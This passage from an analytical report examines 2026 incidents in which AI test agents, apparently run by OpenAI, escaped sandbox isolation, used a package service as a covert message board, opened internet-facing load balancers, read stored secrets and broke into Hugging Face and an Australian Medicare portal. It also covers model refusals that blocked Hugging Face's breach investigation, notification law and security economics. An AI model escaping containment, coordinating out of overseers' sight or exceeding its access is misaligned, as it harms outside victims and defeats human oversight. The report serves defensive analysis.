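OpenAI concludes that a company needs overlapping, independent controls, so that agents must get past all of them simultaneously. *The Defender's Window*, by OpenAI's president, Brockman, makes the same point. "Simultaneously" is a little too optimistic, since an attacker can defeat one control, keep the access, and spend days on the next. In that case, independent controls help mainly if somebody notices the first failure in time.

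A stronger attacker can also make several controls more likely to fail at once. If more capable models raised each control's failure rate from 1% to 10%, two otherwise independent controls would both fail in 1% of attacks, up from 0.01%. Removing a connection altogether should protect better against stronger attackers than a control that relies on the attacker not finding a flaw.

### What OpenAI and Hugging Face changed

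OpenAI hurriedly made its first changes on July 20. It stopped the ExploitGym tests, cut most outbound traffic from the research environment, deleted private links to its web cache, and blocked the creation of new load balancers that accept traffic from the internet. Agents had created some of these load balancers the day before, which changed the network boundary meant to contain them and potentially exposed part of OpenAI's internal systems to outsiders.

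OpenAI's longer-term plan addresses most of the weaknesses that the agents exploited. It bars high-risk workloads from reaching the internet, either directly or through other systems. It also calls for two separate layers of network isolation, one around each sandbox and one around the cluster, and controls that stop workloads from changing their own isolation boundaries. If OpenAI carries this out, a repeat of the July breach would require several new failures.

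It isn't clear how much of the plan OpenAI has finished. Its August report lists these measures under "Changes made", but describes many as still in progress. For example, it says OpenAI is restricting outbound access and is isolating, restricting or replacing the services that workloads can still reach. The work on those services matters most, because one overlooked service could reopen the route.

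Hugging Face's repairs are narrower, which fits the different problems it had. It closed the flaws in how its workers handled datasets, rebuilt the compromised machines, and blocked the local address where programs could get a machine's credentials. The July disclosure doesn't mention moving file previews into a separate program without credentials. Without a change like that, the next flaw in the preview software could again expose whatever the workers can read.

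Outsiders can check only a few of these changes.

| Change | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's new sandboxes and network limits | Nothing directly |
| Hugging Face's stricter cluster rules and rebuilt machines | Nothing directly |
| Hugging Face's fixes to dataset processing | Researchers with permission can test the public service |
| JFrog's fixes to the package service | Customers can install and test the corrected versions |

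The study by Wijk and colleagues does not fill this gap, because it covered the agents' behavior up to July 13 and not the later repairs. OpenAI is developing tools that use its own models to test the new environment. An outside team could also test it by putting a harmless program in a sandbox and trying to get a message out by any route. If the attempt failed, that would be better evidence of isolation than the company's description of its own network, though it would not prove that no route exists.

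Information about the package service has also become harder to get. In July, JFrog's public release notes listed the flaws a new version fixed. By November, JFrog's *Artifactory Self-Managed Releases* (2026) directed readers to a customer login for detailed notes. This may slow attackers who study fixes to find the flaws behind them, but it makes it harder for other companies to judge a supplier's software before relying on it.

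### Pinning package versions

Pinning means telling the build system to install one exact version of a package instead of the newest. A lock file does the same for every package that the chosen one depends on. It can also record a fingerprint, or hash, of each file, so the installer rejects any file that doesn't match.

The fingerprint matters because a version number is a label that can be pointed at different code, which is what the attackers who poisoned Trivy did with its old versions. Projects that had pinned the code's fingerprint would have been safe.

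Pinning postpones the decision to trust a new version, but somebody eventually has to update. If a developer updates the lock file in the two hours when a malicious version is available, the file will record that version and its fingerprint, and every later build will install it.

### Waiting before adopting a new version

A waiting period, often called a cooldown, makes a company much less likely to install a malicious package version, because others may discover it and the registry can remove it first. InfoQ (2026) reports that version 26.1 of pip, the standard installer for Python packages, can ignore anything uploaded in the past seven days.

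InfoQ cites engineer William Woodruff's review of ten well-known supply-chain attacks. In eight, the attackers had less than a week before someone stopped them. Waiting seven days before installing new releases would also have kept both malicious LiteLLM releases out of builds that installed the package from PyPI, since PyPI blocked each within about three hours. In October, the wait would not have protected customers who used LiteLLM's ready-to-run copies, because pip doesn't install those.

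PyPI's record suggests that even a shorter wait would stop many attacks. In 2025 it received more than 2,000 malware reports and closed 66% within four hours and 92% within a day, according to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook, but more than 160 took longer. These times presumably start when somebody reports the malware, so they exclude any time it went unnoticed. PyPI has only one full-time employee for this work, so a surge of malicious packages could slow its response.

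If everyone waits to install new releases, malware might go undiscovered, though the evidence for this is mixed. The 15 systems that ran Claude's malicious package apparently all belonged to security companies, which would keep checking new packages even if every ordinary user waited. But according to Trend Micro, the March LiteLLM malware was discovered because it crashed a machine, which might have taken longer if nobody had installed it early. The best arrangement is probably for scanners to examine new releases immediately while ordinary companies wait.

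Attackers can try to avoid the wait by adding a malicious file to an old, trusted release. SecurityWeek reports that PyPI now refuses new files for releases more than 14 days old. GitHub has also made a three-day wait the default in its automatic update tool, so many developers will get some protection without turning it on.

### When waiting is dangerous

A new version may fix a flaw that attackers are already using. JFrog's package service provides two examples from the summer of 2026.

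MITRE's *CVE-2026-42016* (2026), the official record of one flaw, credits an OpenAI researcher with finding it. By July 27, JFrog had released a fix for the flaws OpenAI had reported, apparently including this one. On that date, the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no known attacks using the flaw. CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited flaws more than six weeks later, on September 11, so a company that waited a week before updating would probably have been fine.

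Companies had much less time to patch another flaw. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026) describes the affected versions as of August 28, and CISA listed the flaw as exploited on September 2. If the fix came out on August 28, a company that strictly waited seven days before installing updates would have stayed vulnerable for at least two days after attacks were publicly known. Wiz's *Loud, Fast, and Everywhere* reports that attackers combined both flaws with a third.

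GitHub's tool handles this by exempting security updates from the three-day wait. The exemption works only if the tool can identify which updates fix security flaws. JFrog's public notice for its November 3 patch doesn't explain why it was released, so a customer has to log in or contact support to learn how urgent it is. A tool should also rely on an independent security notice instead of the package's own description, because otherwise an attacker could label a malicious release an urgent fix.

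JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) says that JFrog updates its cloud customers' systems, while customers who run the software themselves have to install the fixes. It also reports that OpenAI had a fully patched system less than two days after the first security event, and calls that turnaround "the new bar". Patching this quickly helps against known flaws, but the July agents found new ones.

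If a company can't update immediately, it can isolate the vulnerable service by restricting access to it or disconnecting it from the internet, which makes waiting to update less risky.

### Signed build records

An attestation is a signed record of how a package was built. Willison explains in *PyPI now supports digital attestations* that it lets a user confirm that a known build system made the package from a particular project's source code. An ordinary signature shows only that someone with the right key signed the file.

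PyPI announced support for attestations in November 2024, when projects had already published more than 20,000 of them (PyPI, 2024). More than 50,000 projects now use Trusted Publishing, which lets them produce attestations automatically with the standard publishing tool.

Brett Cannon (2026), a longtime Python developer, argued that attestations and lock files would have helped in the March attack on LiteLLM. The attackers uploaded the malicious versions directly, without using LiteLLM's build system. If LiteLLM's earlier versions had come with attestations, their absence from the new ones would have been a warning. But customers' installers would have had to check for attestations and refuse packages without them.

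An attestation for the malicious October release would have been as misleading as its valid signatures, because LiteLLM's own pipeline built it.

| Defense | Trivy, March | LiteLLM, March | LiteLLM, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinning to a fingerprint | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Waiting seven days | Not for old versions whose labels changed | Yes | Yes, for installs from PyPI |
| Checking attestations | Unclear | Yes, if LiteLLM had published them | No |

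The "Yes" in the pinning row applies to a customer who had pinned a safe version, did not update during the attack, and used the software in a form that the pin covered.

Build records can still help after an attack. Martin-Jones reports in *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support* that when attackers compromised the Python package Ultralytics, responders used its attestations and publishing records to trace what had happened. Once the malicious versions are identified, other companies know which machines to check. Attestations are worth having for this reason, but waiting before installing new releases has a better record of keeping malware out.

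### Do security standards cover harm to other companies?

The main standards written for AI developers focus on preventing theft. In 2024 the research organization RAND published a framework for protecting model weights, the learned numbers that encode a model's abilities. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* summarizes the framework, which identifies 38 methods of attack and defines five security levels. Each level is meant to resist a more capable attacker than the last, up to the best-resourced governments at the fifth level (SL5).

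Irregular's chief executive co-wrote that report. Later, during Irregular's own tests, models from three developers broke into outside organizations from Irregular's test environment, although nobody had stolen any weights. A framework like the report's can therefore miss attacks by the models themselves, which can happen even when a developer protects its weights very well.

RAND later extended the framework to algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how behind AI progress. These are harder to protect because they are spread across code, documents and people. The extension is more relevant to the Mercor breach, which may have exposed several developers' training methods at once. But it still concerns the theft of secrets, and it describes levels of protection without requiring any.

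The most detailed successor is the SL5 Task Force's *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026). Its first version sets out 43 controls that build on NIST SP 800-53, a general US government catalog. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* lists supply-chain security among the project's aims, which should help protect developers from compromised suppliers. The first version concentrates on facilities, hardware and staff because these take years to prepare. It aims for SL5 protection by 2028 or 2029, though OpenAI could disconnect a package service much sooner.

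Some protections against the theft of model weights also protect other companies. The SL5 design puts systems with direct access to weights in separate enclaves inside an isolated network, so an intruder there would have trouble attacking anyone outside. But a model doesn't need to move its weights to cause harm. In a typical cybersecurity test, the model runs on one set of machines and its commands run on another. Sealing off the machines that hold the weights does little to protect other companies if the machines that run its commands can reach the internet.

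Limits on outgoing data have a similar weakness, because they can slow the theft of a model without stopping an attack on another company. If a cluster could send only 10 kilobytes a second, copying out a one-terabyte model would take more than three years, but uploading a 10-kilobyte malicious file to another company would take one second. OpenAI's plan includes watching for unusually large transfers, which is useful against theft but could easily miss such an attack.

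The general NIST catalog includes an optional control for detecting and blocking outgoing traffic that threatens other organizations' systems. A standard for AI developers could make that control mandatory wherever models run untrusted code, and require an outside tester to look for indirect routes through intermediate systems. Most of this would need no new buildings or hardware, so developers could start well before 2028.

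## How do companies learn that a breach has reached them?

Some companies detect the intruder themselves. Others hear from whoever caused the breach or found the stolen data, often weeks later. In July 2026 Hugging Face detected the attack on its systems but didn't know who was behind it. OpenAI knew that its agents were misbehaving, but not that they had attacked Hugging Face. The companies connected the two incidents on July 20, a week after the attack ended, when they compared stolen credentials. The main laws on AI incidents might not have sped this up, because they don't require developers to tell victims, only regulators.

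### What OpenAI missed before the attack

OpenAI's staff noticed warning signs at least three times before the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission.

On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged a port sweep, in which a program checks many machines to see which services respond. OpenAI reports that responders traced the sweep to ExploitGym. They also realized that agents were using the package service as a message board and as a way to reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop.

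Another alert followed on July 5, after the package service crashed, and this time responders found that somebody had taken over the service. But the leaders in charge of the response didn't know about the message board or understand the significance of agents working together, according to OpenAI's August summary. Others at the company had identified the message board eight days earlier. The leaders therefore treated the problem as a compromised server, and the cybersecurity tests soon resumed.

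These alerts did not point to Hugging Face, so OpenAI could not have used them to warn the company of the July attack. OpenAI could still have stopped the tests. If anyone at OpenAI had noticed the exposed user tokens that its agents used in May, it might also have given Hugging Face a useful warning about them. Hugging Face would then have had more than six weeks to look for other exposed tokens.

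### How the two companies made the connection

| Date | What OpenAI knew | What Hugging Face knew |
|---|---|---|
| June 27 | Its test agents were scanning its network and leaving each other messages | Nothing about the agents |
| July 5 | Somebody had taken over its package service | Nothing about the agents |
| July 13 | Nothing about the attack on Hugging Face | AI agents had broken in and stolen credentials |
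| July 17 | Hugging Face had suffered an attack by unidentified agents | OpenAI was worried about its own data |
| July 19 | Agents were misusing accounts on its package service | The attacker was still unidentified |
| July 20 | Its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face | The attacker was probably OpenAI's agents |

It isn't clear exactly when Hugging Face detected the attack. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, which implies that it detected the attack on Saturday, July 11. But Hugging Face wrote on Thursday, July 16 that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week". Both could be right if its AI-based alert system flagged something on Saturday and people confirmed it on Monday. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches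 a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests the weekend had slowed its response.

The July 16 disclosure correctly said that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack, but Hugging Face didn't know which model the system used. The agents had worked through the container on Modal and popular public services, so most of the traffic didn't lead back to OpenAI.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected its data. (*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) lists this contact under July 16, based on a conference talk, but OpenAI's later report dates it to July 17.) Each company had half of the evidence. Hugging Face had records of the break-in and knew which credentials the attacker had taken. OpenAI had the agents' messages and test records but had not yet connected them with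 an attack on anyone else.

At 12:03 UTC on July 19, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual requests involving its package service's accounts. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours later. On July 20, they found Hugging Face credentials among the files agents had stored in the Organization 1 account and asked Hugging Face to revoke those credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because of its own breach.

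The matching credentials were a strong clue because few people should have a company's production credentials. But two thieves can steal the same credential, so the match alone did not prove that OpenAI's agents were responsible. Hugging Face then reported that its investigators had also found the Organization 1 account and the network name of OpenAI's package service. Together, the three clues made a coincidence very unlikely.

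OpenAI doesn't say when Hugging Face found that network name, or whether the name was recognizable as OpenAI's. If Hugging Face had it by July 17, the companies might have connected the incidents three days sooner by briefly comparing clues. This would have done little to protect Hugging Face, which had already shut the agents out, but OpenAI had more to gain. On July 19, its agents took control of a research cluster and read 956 stored secrets. OpenAI might have prevented this if it had stopped the tests on July 17.

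The "ten days" reported by Tom's Hardware runs from the attack on July 11 to OpenAI's public statement on July 21. That is a fair measure of how long Hugging Face's users waited to learn who was responsible, but OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on the day it found the credentials. Most of the delay occurred because OpenAI had not noticed what its agents were doing.

OpenAI has since set deadlines for its staff. Its monitors should notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of finding worrying behavior, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If the staff can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the activity. Under that rule, staff would probably have paused the test on June 27. OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach, though it improved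 this monitoring after learning what to look for. OpenAI's plan calls for someone to coordinate notices to affected outsiders "where appropriate", but sets no deadline for sending them.

### How long other victims waited

A victim may learn of a breach late because nobody noticed it sooner, or because the company that noticed it was slow to pass on the news. Faster monitoring helps with the first problem, and a notification deadline helps with the second.

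| Breach | When it happened | When the first company found it | When the affected party heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixpanel to OpenAI | By November 9, 2025 | November 8 or 9 | Soon afterwards, but OpenAI got the stolen data on November 25 |
| Context.ai to Vercel's customers | March 2026 | March, but it missed the stolen tokens until April | April 19, from Vercel |
| Anthropic's earliest known incident | January 2026 | August | August at the earliest |
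| OpenAI to the Australian government | June 19, 2026, Australian time | By August 12 | September 10 |

The Australian case had both kinds of delay. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), based on documents released to parliament, reports that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12, 54 days after the agent got in. OpenAI then took another 29 days to notify Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal.

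OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or credentials. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), the company said it delayed because it wanted to finish its investigation and then give a detailed account. OpenAI now accepts that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said it had taken "way too long" (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*, 2026).

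An early notice would have been useful even without a full account. Services Australia's staff confirmed the flaw in September, so it had apparently stayed open throughout those 29 days to anyone else who found it. Services Australia could have started fixing it knowing little more than which page was affected and what the agent had done there.

The government then handled the notice slowly. OpenAI had emailed an inbox for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day, and nobody saw the message for almost 36 hours. The agency took until September 15 to confirm the flaw. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator heard about it nine days after the email arrived. OpenAI had offered a briefing, but Bot Mutiny reports that Services Australia did not ask the company for details until September 22.

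Mixpanel warned OpenAI about the breach early but took much longer to send the details. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), Mixpanel discovered the breach on November 8 and told OpenAI shortly afterward. OpenAI dates the discovery to November 9 and says it received the stolen dataset on November 25. It announced the breach the next day and began notifying affected users. Sixteen days is a long time to wait for this data, because a thief can start sending fraudulent emails to the stolen addresses on the first day.

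Context.ai could not have given Vercel's customers a useful warning in March because it had missed the theft of the tokens. When a breach spreads through several companies, each one may have to discover its own break-in before it can warn the next. A company can also learn about a breach from one that was hit later, as Context.ai learned about part of this breach from Vercel.

Anthropic found its incidents only by searching old test records. The search began on July 23, so before then Anthropic could not have told the organizations that its models had broken into them. Anthropic took at least six months to find the January incident.

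A notice can also reach a service but not the owner of the account that was used. On July 28, OpenAI wrote that it was still directly notifying the owners of the four other services where its agents had used accounts. It added that the agents had only read from two of those accounts. The services may be the only ones who know how to reach the account owners, so OpenAI may have to rely on them to pass the warning on.

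### When AI models refuse to help investigators

Hugging Face wanted to use AI to reconstruct the order of the attacking agents' actions, list the credentials involved, and separate real damage from decoy activity. The first models it tried refused much of this work because the logs were full of real attack commands, which set off the models' safeguards. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reported that the safeguards blocked malware analysis and other parts of the investigation.

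Hugging Face didn't initially name the models, but Fortune (2026) later identified them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download and run. According to Hugging Face, the analysis then took hours instead of the usual days.

Hugging Face ran the model on its own machines, so it also didn't have to send the logs, or the credentials in them, to another company. This helps limit spread, because a breach like the one at Fireworks could expose credentials in an investigator's prompts.

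The case for refusing is that the model usually can't verify who sent a request. An attacker could submit the same logs and ask why a command had failed or which of the stolen credentials looked most valuable. This kind of misuse does happen. OALABS Research's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* describes files recovered from an attacker who had used Claude Code for most of the attacks and OpenAI's Codex for some of the work. The attacker evidently got a lot of help despite the safeguards, so the files are also evidence that refusals don't reliably stop attackers. Hugging Face says its own experience is not an argument against safeguards.

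A developer can verify a security team's identity in advance and then give it a model with fewer restrictions. OpenAI added Hugging Face to such a program, Trusted Access for Cyber, after the two companies connected the incidents. By then Hugging Face had ended the attack and used GLM-5.2 for its analysis. The program covers OpenAI's models, but the reported refusals came from Anthropic's.

Hugging Face advises companies to have a capable model vetted and ready to run on their own machines before an attack. That seems sensible for a company with the hardware and staff to do it. A smaller company may do better to apply early for verified access. It would then have to protect that account especially well, because anyone who stole its credentials could use a model that refuses less.

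### What competitors can share

Companies can share some of the most useful information without revealing much about their models. For example, a company that finds someone else's credential can alert whoever issued it, as GitHub does with keys in public code, or whoever owns it, as OpenAI reportedly did for a Vercel customer.

The finder can sometimes send the issuer a hash of the credential instead of the credential itself, and the issuer compares it with hashes of the credentials it has issued. This works for long random keys but is risky for ordinary passwords, because somebody who intercepts the hash can hash common passwords until one matches.

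Companies can also share indicators, which are traces such as an attacker's internet addresses, account names or file fingerprints. In the July attack, the most useful indicators would have been the Organization 1 account and the name of OpenAI's package service. The popular screenshot and text-sharing sites that the agents used would have been much less useful, because too many innocent people visit them. Hugging Face's July 16 disclosure included no indicators that another company could have checked against its own records. Attackers can read published indicators and change their methods, so a company may prefer to share them privately first.

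An emergency contact is cheaper than either of these. Many organizations publish an address for reporting security flaws, as Services Australia did, but the address is much more useful if someone watches it at all hours and can quickly reach the people allowed to shut a system down. Competing AI companies could exchange phone numbers for these teams before they need them.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, is one place for companies to share warnings about breaches. In March 2025 its members, which by then also included Amazon and Meta, agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous model capabilities. Hugging Face was not a member, and such an agreement would also not cover many of the hosting companies and startups involved in recent breaches.

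A broader option is an information sharing and analysis center, or ISAC, which collects warnings from one industry and passes them to its members. Banking and other industries have used them for years. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for one for AI, led by the Department of Homeland Security. OpenAI's account of the July contacts describes the two companies contacting each other directly and doesn't mention an AI center or the Forum. Direct contact worked only because OpenAI already knew which company's credentials it had found.

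METR has proposed that AI companies systematically record cases of their agents misbehaving and have independent researchers investigate the worst ones, according to The Decoder. If companies shared parts of those records, they could also notice when their agents had attacked the same victim. For example, a shared list of attacked addresses might have explained the traces of an earlier visitor that Anthropic's model found on the real website in Irregular's tests.

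### What the law requires

| Rule | Who must hear | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | The state | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay |
| EU's GDPR, for a supplier handling a customer's personal data | The customer | Without undue delay |

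Since January 2026, SB 53 has required developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, which could be the police, within 24 hours. If a developer's model breaks into another company, the law does not require the developer to notify that company.

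The definition also leaves out many breaches. A stolen model or a loss of control counts only if it leads to death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can count without injury, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The July attack injured nobody. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking but not to provoke attacks on OpenAI's controls, so lawyers could argue for or against a duty to report the attack.

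New York's law gives developers less time to report, but it too directs their reports to the state. A shorter deadline would help Hugging Face or Services Australia only if officials passed the warning on, and they may be slow to do so, as the nine days in Canberra suggest.

In the EU, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, allows five days for an initial report on a serious cybersecurity breach. The EU's AI Act mostly exempts research and testing before a model's release. This exemption could matter for incidents like July's, in which most but not all of the agents ran on an unreleased model.

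The GDPR, the EU's privacy law, is the exception because it requires a breached supplier to tell its customer. The customer then generally has 72 hours to tell a regulator. These rules fit a breach of contact details like Mixpanel's. They would have done little for Hugging Face, which was not OpenAI's customer in these tests. They also cover only personal data, and a company's key to an AI model usually isn't personal data.

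Australia may make breach reporting mandatory, but it hasn't yet. The government accepted a recommendation to "consider" mandatory reporting with a deadline, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that there is no new duty or start date so far, although the Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) makes the decision sound final. The government also examined its own handling of the warning. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C), covers how agencies share information and escalate incidents, as well as what developers should report.

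A law could require developers to tell victims directly. For example, it could give a developer 72 hours to send a preliminary notice once it has good reason to believe its model entered another organization's systems. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had to notify Services Australia by August 15, which was 26 days before it did. Some early notices would turn out to be wrong, and the recipients would spend time checking them. The rule also wouldn't have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the breach. Shortening that delay would have required better monitoring of its agents.

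## Who pays when a breach spreads, and does that make companies careful?

The victims mostly pay, because a company that loses data or money through another company's mistake bears the loss unless a contract, an insurer or a court shifts it. Companies therefore have less reason to stop a breach from spreading to others than to protect themselves. Customers can punish a careless supplier by leaving, and several lawsuits seek to hold OpenAI and other developers responsible for their agents' attacks. But advocacy groups and the state of California brought those suits, not the companies that the agents broke into.

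### When protection pays

*Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2003) examines whether companies will pay for protection when their risk also depends on what others do. Its main example is airlines, which screened their own passengers' bags but not bags transferred from other airlines. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 in 1988 had been transferred from another flight.

The basic model has two identical companies. Protection costs c and stops all direct breaches. Without it, a company suffers a direct breach with probability p and loses L. An unprotected partner passes on a breach with probability q, and the company's own protection cannot stop it.

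Suppose L is $100 million, p is 0.2, q is 0.1 and c is $19 million. The table shows what one company can expect to pay.

| | Its partner protects itself | Its partner does not |
|---|---:|---:|
| The company protects itself | $19 million | $29 million |
| The company does not | $20 million | $28 million |

If its partner is protected, the company should pay for protection, because the $19 million cost is less than the expected loss of pL, or $20 million. If its partner is unprotected, the company still faces an expected loss of $10 million from the partner after paying for its own protection, for a total of $29 million. Doing nothing costs $28 million, rather than $30 million, because the model counts only one loss even if both kinds of breach happen. In this case, protection is worth buying only if it costs less than pL(1 − q), or $18 million.

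Each company's costs are $19 million if both protect themselves and $28 million if neither does. Both outcomes are stable because neither company can save money by changing its choice alone. Each would pay for protection if it trusted the other to do the same.

If protection costs between $20 million and $28 million, each company saves money by not paying for it, whatever its partner does, even though both would be better off if both paid. Trust isn't enough in that case, and someone has to change the costs, for example with a fine or a subsidy.

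### More partners, less reason to pay

In the model's computer-network version, an intruder can spread from one company to all the others. With nine unprotected partners, the chance that none of them passes on a breach is 0.9⁹, or about 39%. Protection is then worth buying only if it costs less than $20 million × 0.39, or about $7.7 million. If all ten companies go unprotected, each can expect to lose about $69 million, though they could have prevented the whole loss by spending $19 million each on protection.

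The threshold falls much less in the airline version. A bomb can explode on only one plane, so each airline's risky bags are spread among its partners. With the same numbers and nine unprotected partners, the threshold falls only to about $18.1 million. Stolen credentials are more like the computer version because a thief can copy them and try them everywhere. But thieves have limited time. The March attack on LiteLLM exposed thousands of organizations, and intruders seem to have entered far fewer, so the real effect probably lies between the two versions.

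When some companies buy protection, they can sometimes lead the rest to buy it too. Suppose protection costs $15 million in the ten-company network. It is worth buying for a company with two unprotected partners, which would gain by paying up to $16.2 million, but not for one with three, whose limit is $14.6 million. Once seven companies commit to buying protection, the other three will follow, because each has at most two unprotected partners. Heal and Kunreuther, in a later general version of the model, show that the smallest group that can lead all the others to buy protection is also the cheapest way to get them to do so.

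### Where AI companies differ from the model

The model assumes that the companies are identical, know all the risks, care only about average costs, and make one all-or-nothing choice. Nearly all of these assumptions are wrong for AI companies, and the errors don't all shift the model's predictions in the same direction.

Some make the problem worse. Vercel could not have taken Context.ai's security into account because it didn't know that an employee had connected the app. A gateway or model hub can also cause far more harm to others than it suffers itself. In the model, a careless company at least risks a large loss of its own, but a leaky test environment may mainly endanger outsiders. OpenAI's agents did steal secrets from OpenAI too, but Anthropic has reported no comparable loss from the tests in which its models attacked other organizations.

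Other differences should make companies more careful. An airline in the model can't inspect transferred bags, but a company can limit what a supplier's token can do, as Okta did before the Drift breach. That protection works even if the supplier is careless. Attackers also choose their targets. In Kunreuther and Heal's example of burglar alarms, a burglar avoids a visibly protected house and goes to the neighbors, who then have more reason to buy alarms. The attackers who went from one hosting platform to the next in October 2026 may similarly have given the platforms they hadn't reached yet more reason to protect themselves.

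Real protection also fails sometimes, as LiteLLM's did in October, and losses can add up.

### Is it safer to rely on a few large providers?

The argument for large providers is that they can afford round-the-clock security staff and spread the cost over many customers, but each failure also reaches more companies. The Next Web raised this objection after the Mercor breach, pointing out that one shared data supplier can expose several rivals' secrets at once.

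Both can be true. In an invented example, one hundred customers can use either one large provider or ten small ones, and each small provider is five times as likely as the large one to suffer a breach.

| | One large provider | Ten small providers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Chance that a given provider suffers a breach in a year | 1% | 5% |
| Customers exposed by one breach | 100 | 10 |
| Average number of customers exposed in a year | 1 | 5 |
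| Chance of at least one breach in a year | 1% | 40% |

An individual customer is safer with the large provider. But total harm may grow faster than the number of customers exposed, for instance because a hundred companies need the same few investigators on the same day. If harm grew with the square of the number of customers exposed, the average yearly harm would be 100 units with the large provider and 50 with the small ones.

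The large provider's advantage also depends on its low failure rate. A store of keys for 100 customers attracts more capable attackers than a store for ten, and if they raised the large provider's failure rate to 5%, it would expose as many customers on average as the small providers do. The incidents of 2025 and 2026 don't show whether large providers fail less often, because attackers got into both well-known platforms and tiny startups, and nobody has published comparable failure rates.

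A large provider can avoid much of the trade-off by keeping its customers' keys in separate compartments. It would have a reason to do so if it had to pay for the harm. But a large company doesn't necessarily have good internal controls. Kunreuther and Heal give the example of Barings, a bank destroyed by a single trader in its Singapore branch.

### Do customers leave?

Some AI developers drop a supplier or suspend work with it after a breach. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel after the theft of its users' contact details and began a review of its other suppliers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI hailed for ‘swift move’ in terminating Mixpanel ties after data breach*. Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely. For a supplier whose business depends on a few AI developers, losing one could cost more than any fine. Mercor's revenue was running at $500 million a year by September 2025.

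But OpenAI kept its projects with Mercor going while it investigated. Customers are least able to leave the suppliers they depend on most, and Mercor is harder to replace than an analytics supplier. Many companies sell website analytics, but few can quickly recruit thousands of doctors, lawyers and engineers to produce training data.

Customers' threat to leave can also backfire, because a supplier that expects to lose customers has a reason to disclose less. Jake Moore of the security company ESET told ITPro that openness now matters more than avoiding embarrassment. That may be true for a breach that will become public anyway, but it's less persuasive when only the supplier knows about the breach.

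Customers could get better security from a shared supplier by making the same demands together. Kunreuther and Heal suggest that an airline association could require members to screen every bag and to refuse bags from airlines that don't. AI developers could similarly require every data contractor or testing firm to meet the same security rules. This would also reassure each developer that its rivals weren't saving money by accepting weaker security.

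None of this helps a victim that isn't a customer. Hugging Face had no role in OpenAI's tests, so it had no business it could take elsewhere.

### Contracts and insurance

A contract can make a supplier pay for the harm it causes, but software and cloud contracts commonly cap the amount at about what the customer paid over the past year. Suppose a company pays a hosting platform $20,000 a year, and thieves use a key stored there to run up a $1 million AI bill. Under such a cap, the company could recover about $20,000, or 2% of its loss. If the same thing happened to 100 customers, they would lose $100 million and the platform would owe about $2 million.

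Contracts also bind only the companies that sign them, and Vercel had no supplier contract with Context.ai. Open-source licenses usually disclaim liability, so companies harmed by the malicious versions of LiteLLM may have little claim against its makers, who may have no better claim against Trivy's. After Anthropic disclosed its models' attacks, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler advised companies to check whether their agreements with model providers, testing firms and sandbox platforms require notice of incidents that reach them from a supplier, including one with which they have no direct relationship. Suppliers may be more willing to accept such a clause than unlimited liability, because it would cost them less.

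Insurance spreads the cost of a breach but doesn't necessarily prevent one. A company with full coverage may become less careful, so insurers inspect customers' security or make them pay part of each loss. An inspection can find missing login checks fairly easily, but it would be much less likely to find a single master key that somebody had listed for revocation and then forgotten to revoke.

The usual kind of policy also does little to limit spread, because each insurer covers its own customer's losses whichever company caused them. In the two-company example, an insurer that knows the partner is unprotected would lower the premium by at most $18 million if its customer spent $19 million on protection. Kunreuther and Heal point out that a single insurer covering both companies could require both to protect themselves and lower each premium by $20 million. But an insurer with many connected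 customers could face claims from all of them after one failure at a shared provider.

### What liability would change

In theory, liability is a better remedy. Kunreuther and Heal calculate that a company liable for all the harm it passed on would protect itself whenever protection cost less than (p + q)L, which is $30 million in the example.

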